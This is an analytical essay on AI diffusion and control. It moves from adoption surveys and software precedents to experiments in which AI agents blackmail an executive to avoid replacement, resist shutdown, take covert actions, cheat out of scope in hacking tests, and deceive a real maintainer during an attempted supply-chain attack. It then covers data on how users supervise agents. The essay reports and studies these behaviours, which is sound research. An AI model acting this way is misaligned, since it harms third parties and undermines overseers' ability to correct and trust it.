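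The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the same idea to national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines Britain's early industrial lead, America's later rise and Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the late twentieth century. He argues that countries gained lasting advantages mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries, and less by inventing them or dominating one new industry. Spreading them required many people with ordinary engineering skills. Japan led in important parts of electronics, for example, but the United States was better at spreading computing through the rest of its economy.

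Forecasts that ignore the later stages have often been wrong. Narayanan cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades.

### Generative AI and the personal computer

The most useful evidence on the spread of AI itself comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), whose survey copies questions the US government asked about computers in the 1980s. The survey covered about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024. About 39% used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached 20% three years after the IBM PC launched, and the internet had reached 20% after two years of commercial traffic.

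However, most people used AI only a little. Bick and colleagues estimated that AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. If it makes those hours 25% more productive, the median result of five randomised studies, labour productivity across the economy would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. In his slides, Narayanan compares the 40% figure with the 0.5% to 3.5% to argue that adoption happens at human speed.

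Critics and defenders of the normal technology thesis still quote these numbers, but the researchers have since raised them. The later figures come from a February 2025 revision, the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, and a public tracker. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* gives the tracker's adoption figures, and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives its figures for hours.

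| Version | Period surveyed | People aged 18–64 using generative AI | Work hours assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | August 2024 | 39% | 0.5–3.5% |
| Revised paper | August and November 2024 | 40% | 1–5% |
| Journal article | Late 2024 | 45% | 1–7% |
| Tracker | Third quarter of 2024 | 44.6% | 4.1% |
| Tracker | Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% | 6.3% |

The tracker's estimate for summer 2024 is above the first paper's range of 0.5% to 3.5%, presumably because the researchers changed how they process the answers. The range therefore probably understates how much people used AI even then. Still, the basic contrast remained in the second quarter of 2026, when more than three fifths of working-age Americans used generative AI but it assisted with only about one work hour in sixteen.

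AI use has outpaced early computer use by much more outside work than at work. In the revised paper, Bick and colleagues found that 27% of workers used AI for their jobs after two years, while 25% had used computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. Price probably explains much of that gap, since computers were expensive and anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Web search or social media might be a fairer comparison, since they also ran on devices that many people already owned.

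The result also depends on which launch year is used. Three popular computers went on sale in 1977, so the 1984 survey could count as year seven instead of year three. Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly from ChatGPT's answers, which is an odd method, but 1981 is defensible because the IBM PC, released that year, was the first computer to sell more than a million units. Hours of use are harder to compare, since the 1984 questions that the survey copied asked whether people used a computer, not for how long, and early computer use may have been shallow too.

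Four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026 suggest that AI use is still limited in most occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did, and which of those they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70% in only one in six. AI use did not reach 70% for any single task. It was lowest in manual work and in work dealing directly with people or equipment. Some of that work involves care or safety, where questions of responsibility may discourage people from using AI.

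Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on what one counts. TechInformed reports on a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys from late 2025. In these surveys, about 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted AI.

Reach (how many people use AI) and intensity (how many hours they use it) support opposite conclusions because they bear on different questions. Intensity matters for predicting when AI will raise living standards, since a tool that nearly everyone uses for five minutes a week will not change much. Reach matters more for misuse because it roughly indicates how many people could try something harmful. Even brief use could be enough, since a person needs only one good answer to a dangerous question, which might take ten minutes to get.

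AI Futures Project similarly argues that time spent using a technology can understate its influence. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon transformed shopping. The group also cites reports that the Trump administration may have taken its tariff formula from a chatbot, though the government denies this. If the reports were true, one short session would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to total assisted hours.

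We can't learn much about agents from either measure. The survey defines generative AI as something that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, which describes a tool. It also counts the worker's hours, not the AI's. If a clerk spends two minutes starting an agent that pays invoices for eight hours, the survey might record two minutes. As firms give AI longer jobs, the share of assisted hours could stay flat or fall while AI does far more of the work. To judge the danger from agents, we would want to know what they can access and how long they run between checks.

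### Four reasons to distrust the record

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate. Slow diffusion supports their economic forecast, while their case on safety depends mainly on control. Showing that adoption delays are weak evidence about catastrophe would therefore not refute their view of safety. But the two arguments overlap in one respect, because Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that safety concerns will keep adoption slow wherever mistakes are serious.

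Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most of these systems still use decades-old statistical methods. They also mention a program that missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when hospitals used it.

AI Futures Project replies that these examples describe the most cautious adopters, while the boldest determine how fast adoption happens. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis program, but its doctors can open ChatGPT today, and one study found that 76% of doctors in its sample had used it for clinical decisions. AI Futures Project also points to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and was back in service soon afterwards. Averages can also hide heavy use. In *Generative Artificial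 Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that the share of assisted hours among American scientists was 10.1% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 3.9% a year earlier, though quarterly figures for one group fluctuate.

The best answer to this objection is that bold adopters usually control only their own affairs. A reckless doctor can harm her patients, but she cannot connect a chatbot to the national blood supply, and the organisations that run such systems tend to be cautious. This answer fails when a bold adopter runs something that many other people depend on, as a large software company does. The objection applies to tool-like AI too, since a doctor can follow bad advice from a tool. It is more serious for agents, because they act without giving her a chance to notice the mistake.

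A second criticism is that widespread adoption may be unnecessary if the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies use the models they invent, so they could put a new model to serious use within days. AI Futures Project adds that these companies face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use AI.

Nuclear weapons are a clear precedent. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine states have them, but the danger has never depended on other states acquiring them. This shows that the objection is sound, since a technology can be dangerous without being widely adopted. It also shows that the objection has nothing to do with agency, because nuclear weapons do not act independently.

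Ding's work suggests a reply, at least for economic power. If countries gained lasting advantages by spreading a technology widely, a few users of an advanced system might gain little unless the rest of the economy adopted it too. But his cases concern growth over decades, and a government with a new weapon doesn't need to raise productivity first. The reply is therefore stronger against the idea that one AI company could quickly outgrow the rest of the world than against fears about military power. Agency matters most in the company case, because AI could speed up a company's research far more if it could run experiments without waiting for people.

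Adoption studies may also measure the wrong thing. Each electric motor improved one factory, so the effect on the economy depended on how many factories had them. Harm doesn't have to depend on how many places use a technology. In 1984 a leak from one pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the average rate at which the world adopted pesticides would not have helped predict it.

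A defender can accept this and turn to the history of accidents. Engineers' long records of exploding boilers, crashed aircraft and chemical leaks show that the damage depends heavily on what people put within a machine's reach, and that safety often improves as engineers learn from smaller failures. This is a good reply only for accidents that leave people able to learn from them, which is the limit Grey and Segerie identified. But Bhopal, like the examples of bold adopters and nuclear weapons, shows that the objection holds even when the technology is only a tool.

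The remaining objection does depend on AI acting by itself. Ordinary adoption requires someone to make a decision at every stage, such as buying a motor or installing a program. An agent that copied itself onto other people's computers, or used accounts without permission, would bypass those decisions, so delays caused by cautious managers would offer little protection.

The best reply is that a copied model still needs somewhere to run. Powerful models need expensive chips, and the owner of those chips may notice a large, unexplained load. An agent could partly avoid this problem by leaving the model where it is and breaking into other computers from there. It would then need only a network connection and some stolen passwords, but the company running the model could still cut the agent off if it noticed in time.

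### Three machines that outran their owners

Software has already acted without anyone choosing to adopt it, and faster than people could respond. The closest precedents are probably the Morris worm of 1988, the flash crash of 2010 and the failure at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

| Event | Time course | Damage | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | Spread across the internet overnight; most sites recovered within days | Perhaps 6,000 of 60,000 connected computers; official estimates ran from $100,000 to $10 million | Administrators disconnected computers, and university programmers wrote fixes |
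| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Steepest fall within minutes; prices largely recovered in under half an hour | The Dow Jones share index fell about 1,000 points, or 9%, at its lowest; exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades | An automatic five-second pause in trading |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | About 45 minutes | More than $460 million | Staff eventually shut off the faulty system |

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm, a program that copied itself between computers by exploiting security flaws and guessing weak passwords. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, so that copies wouldn't pile up. Morris worried that administrators would fake a yes to keep the worm out, so he made it install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. This was far too often, and the extra copies slowed many computers until they were useless. After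 Morris saw what was happening, a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message.

The Morris worm may have reached a tenth of the internet in a night, though nobody chose to adopt it. That estimate rests on an often-repeated rough guess of 6,000 infected machines. The worm is a precedent for software that spreads without anyone's agreement, and it shows that a program can do this without being intelligent or having aims of its own.

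The flash crash began with an ordinary sale of futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion by an investment company, according to a joint report by two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The company set a program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

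Each trading program was doing roughly what its owner had set it to do, but the programs reacted to one another in ways that caused trouble. This makes the crash a better precedent for many firms' agents dealing with each other than for one rogue system. People also contributed, including a trader in London who later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market, although experts disagree about how much he affected the crash. The first effective response was automatic. A mechanism at the futures exchange detected a danger of runaway prices and paused trading for five seconds.

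At Knight Capital, staff had time to act but made matters worse. According to a 2013 SEC order, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new code switched on an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The function kept sending orders to the market after it had already filled them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made them fail in the same way. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year.

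These programs had no goals of their own, but like the thermostat and the landmine, they acted unsupervised. Nobody individually approved the worm's infections or Knight's four million trades. The worm also entered computers without their owners' authorisation, although it was following Morris's code. The trading programs used access that their owners had given them.

These cases also show that a person with an off-switch may act too slowly or press the wrong switch, so Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for automatic stops looks sensible. But exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares only after the flash crash, and the US government funded its first national computer emergency team only after the worm, though both then acted quickly.

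These cases differ from one involving a capable AI agent in what happened after people responded. The worm didn't look for new flaws when programmers closed the ones it used, and Knight's software didn't hide its orders. A capable agent with a reason to continue might look for other flaws and hide what it was doing. Much of the damage was also easy to undo, because administrators could restore computers and exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades. The three cases are therefore good evidence about speed and neglected safeguards, but little evidence about a system that plans around the people trying to stop it.

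### Electricity, a new species or a bureaucracy

Choosing a reference class means deciding which features of AI matter. Electricity resembles AI in that it has uses almost everywhere and brings benefits only after people reorganise their work. That makes it a reasonable guide to productivity and wages, but a much weaker guide to control, since engineers never had to wonder whether a motor was behaving well only because they were watching. In a longer version of his argument, Paul David (1989) warned that his analogy between computers and electrical technology would have many limitations if readers took it very literally.

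At the other extreme, some writers compare advanced AI to a new species. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison draws attention to unintended and irreversible harm. People have driven many animals to extinction without hating them, often just by taking their land.

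Animals evolved to survive and reproduce, while developers select AI systems for being useful enough to sell, which weakens the comparison between AI and a wild competitor. Dogs are also a species, and people bred them to be companions. Commercial selection doesn't guarantee safety, since a very useful system could still have a dangerous flaw. The larger problem is that the comparison is circular, because AI belongs in a class with rival species only if it will have lasting aims of its own, which is the point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), complain that utopian and dystopian writers alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

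Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, propose a third comparison. They think large models resemble writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and democratic elections, all of which help people use information others have gathered. A price, for instance, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without hearing about it. Similarly, a language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing into something people can search, combine and rewrite.

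Such summaries leave things out, sometimes with terrible results. Farrell and colleagues cite central banks, which reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. They add that societies eventually built institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, to limit the damage from older social technologies. Building these institutions took long, deliberate effort, and they worked unevenly.

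Farrell and colleagues also claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger won't change this. They contrasted large models with "more agentive systems" such as robots, but companies now build agents out of large models, so this claim has held up less well. They did accept that an artificial system could in principle perceive the world, revise its beliefs and form new goals as people do. In a 2026 essay excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi still object to writers who expect AI to dissolve human institutions.

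The comparison remains useful even if they are wrong about agents. Markets and bureaucracies have shaped people's lives for centuries without anyone directing them as a whole. Shalizi, in a passage quoted in Programmable Mutter, describes them as having a "drive" to expand, and chooses that word because "agenda" and "purpose" would make them sound too human. A market can ruin a town that nobody wanted to harm, and no single person can switch it off. The argument that history is a poor guide to AI leaves out such systems because it covers only tools.

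Both kinds of institution still depend on people at every point. A clerk may notice an absurd tax demand and tear it up, and traders can refuse to deal at a price that makes no sense. But during the flash crash, many of the participants were programs, and some bought and sold shares for a penny.

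## Experiments: what models do when given goals and tools

Knight Capital's software did damage because of an installation mistake, and it did nothing to evade the staff who tried to stop it. To find out whether language models behave differently, researchers give a model a goal, some tools and a limit, and count how often it exceeds the limit. The most informative experiments change one condition at a time, for example by removing the goal.

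### With and without a goal

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* began with a single demonstration. Claude Sonnet 3.6 played "Alex", an agent that handled a fictional company's email and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It used a computer desktop to read the messages. It learned that the company would replace it that afternoon with a system that had a more global outlook, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It then emailed him a veiled threat to expose the affair.

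Anthropic next built a faster version that supplied the emails as plain text, and ran it 100 times on each of 16 models. Twelve of them attempted blackmail in more than half of their runs, with Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash highest at 96%. The other four attempted it in at most 15% of runs. One of the four, Llama 4 Maverick, never attempted it until Anthropic added a little to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12%.

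In those runs the model faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans. Anthropic also tested each condition alone. In the threat-only version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement was described as a better model with the same priorities. In the conflict-only version, the model read emails saying it would not be replaced. Some models behaved harmfully in each version. None did when there was neither a threat nor a conflict, so discovering an affair was not enough on its own to produce blackmail.

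The study provides less evidence about what tools contribute. A clean comparison would give one model the same dilemma twice, once as a chatbot advising a person and once as an agent with a working email account. Sonnet 3.6 attempted blackmail both on the desktop and in 87% of its text runs, but both versions cast it as an agent that could send email without approval. Anthropic reports that models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes took harmful actions in these scenes, which suggests that a model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent.

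The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since varied many more conditions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 features of a model's situation. Six features, such as a threat to the model's operation or the presence of human monitors, were called strategic because they would matter to a system pursuing an aim of its own. The other six, such as the date of the scene or an instruction to behave well, would not change what such a system stood to gain.

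The researchers built 11 simulated environments and ran 23 models more than 600,000 times in total, switching the features on and off at random. In one kind of test, a model came across messages that proposed restricting it, and the researchers checked whether it deleted them.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving a model an explicit goal multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5. Implying that the people involved wanted something different had a similar effect. If a model deleted the messages in 10% of runs, multiplying the odds by 1.5 would raise that to about 14%. Anthropic's scenes produced a much larger increase, presumably because they combined several pressures and removed the alternatives.

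Strategic features explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour overall, and between 30% and 70% for most models. AISI notes that the split depends partly on which features the researchers chose. More capable models did not respond more to strategic features in general, though there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to conflicting goals.

### With and without a prohibition

In the same AISI study, telling the model not to take actions that people would disapprove of was one of the most effective ways to reduce unsanctioned behaviour. Encouraging it to consult people when unsure also helped. Anthropic, however, found that models often disobeyed direct commands not to blackmail anyone or leak documents. The two findings are compatible because an instruction can make misconduct rarer without preventing it.

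In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known test of whether AI models obey a shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had models work through simple questions on a computer, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a notice warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. The researchers ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. In the most extreme case, a model interfered with the script in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

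*Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also raises the question of whether tests in which models stay on to answer a few more questions can support the much stronger claim that leading future systems will resist shutdown even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. Models also obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it appeared in the developer's standing instructions than when it appeared in the user's message, which is odd because a system determined to stay on would have no obvious reason to care where the instruction appeared.

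Training can change a model's behavior more than a sentence in a prompt can. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They compared the same models before and after training them to reason about rules against deception. Across 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that faced a thousand such situations a day would still take about four covert actions daily.

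AISI has also counted rule-breaking in its ordinary tests of hacking ability, which were not designed to tempt models into it. The model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, and the rules say which parts it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal. All five models that AISI examined tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8% of runs.

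These are minimum figures, because AISI used another AI model to review the transcripts and it may have missed cases. AISI also did not test the tasks without rules, so it can't tell from the rates how much the rules helped. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a good deal. Asking the models was not a reliable check. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that they often failed to admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

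### The 122 runs on the live internet

In July 2026 AISI compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks that agents try to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain which uses of the internet were allowed.

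In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The runs were less independent than these counts suggest, because one agent publicly offered to collaborate and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

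The most serious case was a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software that other people use. A Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real public project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

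AISI's mistakes contributed. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the information they needed. They didn't try to break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says the margin was narrow in several cases.

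The agents' actions were unauthorised, because AISI had told them which networks they could attack. Nobody had told them not to deceive strangers online, but it seems too generous to conclude that they broke no rule. A firm that hires a locksmith to test its doors doesn't need to forbid him from breaking into the house next door. Still, the vague instructions make this a less clear-cut case of disobedience than a model ignoring an explicit ban.

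### Two tests that disagree about GPT-6 Astra

AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The cyber classifiers were again off, but the agents ran in a simulation where they could not reach live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the company's own test, in which models faced hard or impossible tasks without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The table shows both sets of results alongside the cheating rates, and a dash means there is no figure.

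| Model | Attempted to cheat in AISI's hacking tasks | Completed a simulated supply-chain attack (AISI) | Exceeded its authorised scope (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 29.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – | – |

Astra looks worse than Sol in AISI's test and far better in OpenAI's. This may be partly because completing an attack takes skill as well as a willingness to go out of scope. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI test in which Astra got through a simulated company network in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and Sol never did. A more skilful model would complete more attacks even if it attempted no more of them. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because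 AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often.

OpenAI's test may also have been closer to what the company trained Astra to do. OpenAI based the test on lessons from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), now cautions that a lack of failures in its evaluations doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. That evidence is more relevant to everyday work than a simulated attack is, but it comes from the model's developer.

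Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol. But Astra's written reasoning also gives monitors less information. Partly for this reason, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

AISI then reworded its instructions to confine the models to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets outside that list. This was the most direct test of an explicit limit among AISI's simulated attacks.

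Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply should have made no difference, because no manager can authorise an attack on a stranger's software, though an employee given the same answer by a manager might also feel free to go ahead. For a firm that relies on approvals, a request for permission is a safeguard only if someone reads it and the agent waits for a clear answer.

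### Objections to the experiments

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI made an influential criticism of this research in 2025. They compared the research to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' behaviour. They called for clearer theories, proper control conditions and more careful language.

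Anthropic's study had a control condition, but its language fits the complaint. It attributed the models' harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", a phrase in the material reprinted by *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic had also prompted every model to deliberate about its next steps, so some of the deliberation in the transcripts is there because the researchers asked for it.

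Critics also complain that the scenarios are contrived. Anthropic deliberately designed its scenarios to make blackmail look like the only way out, with emails implying that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody senior was available. Anthropic says models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when they had them. A blackmail rate of 96% under these conditions can't be used to estimate how often a company's email agent will blackmail someone, but it does show that the models' safety training hadn't ruled out such behaviour.

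More ordinary pressures can have an effect too. Fanatical Futurist (2025) describes a study led by Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, in which fairly realistic pressures such as looming deadlines dramatically increased misbehaviour. AISI's 122 runs are also a partial answer, because AISI was comparing two cyber ranges and wasn't looking for misconduct. Still, it had told the agents to break into computer systems, an unusual job in which getting round obstacles is the point.

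Evidence from ordinary use would be a better answer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined over 18,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. The centre found nearly 700 incidents in which AI acted against users' intentions or deceptively, including kinds of behaviour researchers had previously seen only in experiments. This suggests that such behaviour also occurs outside laboratories, but we can't use these transcripts to estimate how common it is, because people are more likely to post a conversation in which something went wrong.

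Another possible explanation is that the models are playing a part. A mailbox that contains an affair, a five o'clock deadline and an unreachable boss resembles the opening of a thriller, and a model that has learned from fiction may continue the story. The threat is just as harmful to the executive if the model was only imitating a villain, but the explanation matters for prediction because it implies that misconduct should be rarer in dull settings. The cheating rates of 8% to 14% come from duller tasks and are much lower than most of the blackmail rates, although cheating in a test and blackmail are too different for this comparison to prove much.

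Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether its situation was real before acting, and found that it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. One might expect the opposite if models were merely playing along with an obvious test. The finding is only a correlation, since whatever led Claude towards blackmail might also have led it to say the situation was real. Apollo and OpenAI provided stronger evidence by changing how aware a model was of being tested. Greater awareness reduced covert actions, so tests may make models look safer than they are.

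Recognising a test could have the opposite effect in hacking exercises, where attacking a fake target is harmless. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results. It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets in the live runs were real people, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

A model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation does more to excuse its actions than to protect anyone else from them. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* concerns four cases in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Short tests can also miss problems that take time to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control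 Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only after Anthropic had begun monitored internal use.

Finally, AISI switched off safeguards that customers normally can't remove, so its results don't describe the products people buy. OpenAI designs its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. But blocking an action doesn't explain why the model attempted it, and researchers who want to learn what a model tends to do have a good reason to remove the safeguards. The experiments also give some support to the argument that human use decides the outcome, because in every one of them people chose what the agents could access and which safeguards were missing, though not what the agents then did with that access.

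### Whether any model had goals of its own

The researchers set up all of these experiments so that the models acted unsupervised. "Alex" could send email without approval, and AISI's agents worked through many steps alone. Because this was a condition of the tests, it isn't a finding about the models.

The experiments found that models from several developers took unauthorised actions, going past limits that their instructions stated or clearly implied, sometimes despite an explicit ban. They usually did so to pursue a goal that somebody had given them. AISI says the agents in the 122 runs acted as they did to complete the task it had set. Palisade's models had questions left to answer, and cheating in a hacking exercise is still a way to find the hidden string. These cases are closer to the payment agent that splits an invoice to clear the queue by Friday than to a machine with plans of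 its own.

The strongest candidate for a goal of a model's own comes from Anthropic's threat-only condition. The researchers had assigned no objective, and the replacement model would have served the company at least as well, yet some models still acted to prevent the replacement. Training may have left those models with a tendency to preserve themselves. But an email agent has an implied job that it can't do once the company removes it, and a model might simply reproduce how fictional characters respond to such threats. Even an imitated drive for survival would count as a model's own goal if it guided behavior across many situations, but a single scenario can't show whether it does.

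AISI's study of 12 features has the same difficulty, though it uses far more data. The models behaved to some extent as if they were pursuing aims that conflicted with those of the people involved. AISI says it can't yet tell whether they really were, or whether a conflict in the prompt made the chance to delete a message more noticeable.

A better test would follow one model through many unrelated jobs and see whether its rule-breaking kept serving the same goal. Suppose a model handling payments prioritized invoices from the company that hosts it, and later recommended that company to someone seeking advice on moving offices. Neither task would explain the preference, and if no developer or user had asked for it, there would be a serious possibility that the model had a goal of its own.

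## Observation: how much people let AI do on its own

Outside the laboratory, customers decide how much an agent may do unsupervised, and records now show which software they connect to agents and how often they step in.

### What agents can reach

An agent can affect only what its tools let it affect. A tool here is a function the model can call, such as one that searches the web or pays an invoice. Most large AI developers support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. Programmers publish small programs called MCP servers, which each offer one or more tools. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 of these tools from the public sites GitHub and Smithery. They date from November 2024 to February 2026.

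A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model about 81% of the time.

Action tools make up only 36% of the tools programmers have published, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, account for much of the rise. They are hard to restrict because an agent can use the same browser to download an invoice or malware.

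To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools belong to occupations in the middle of the scale, such as computer systems administration. These ratings can understate the stakes of a particular tool because they apply to the whole job. For example, a tool that can erase a company's live database would probably also be rated in the middle.

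Finance stands out for having more action tools than its stakes would predict. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase, compared with about 36-fold for agent tools of all kinds, so payments don't seem to have spread unusually fast.

Downloads are a rough guide to use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers nine tools that edit a calendar and one that reads it, someone who installs it only to read the calendar adds nine action uses to the total. The data also leave out private tools.

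Even a perfect count of tools would be a poor measure of autonomy, because a firm could give the same payment tool to an agent that asks a person about every invoice or to one that never asks.

### Who watches the steps

The most detailed public records of how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells the agents it measures, so it benefits if they look both capable and well supervised. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and from the company's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access Claude.

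At that time, Claude Code asked the user by default to approve each action. The median turn, from when Claude started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

People let Claude do more without approval as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users had switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

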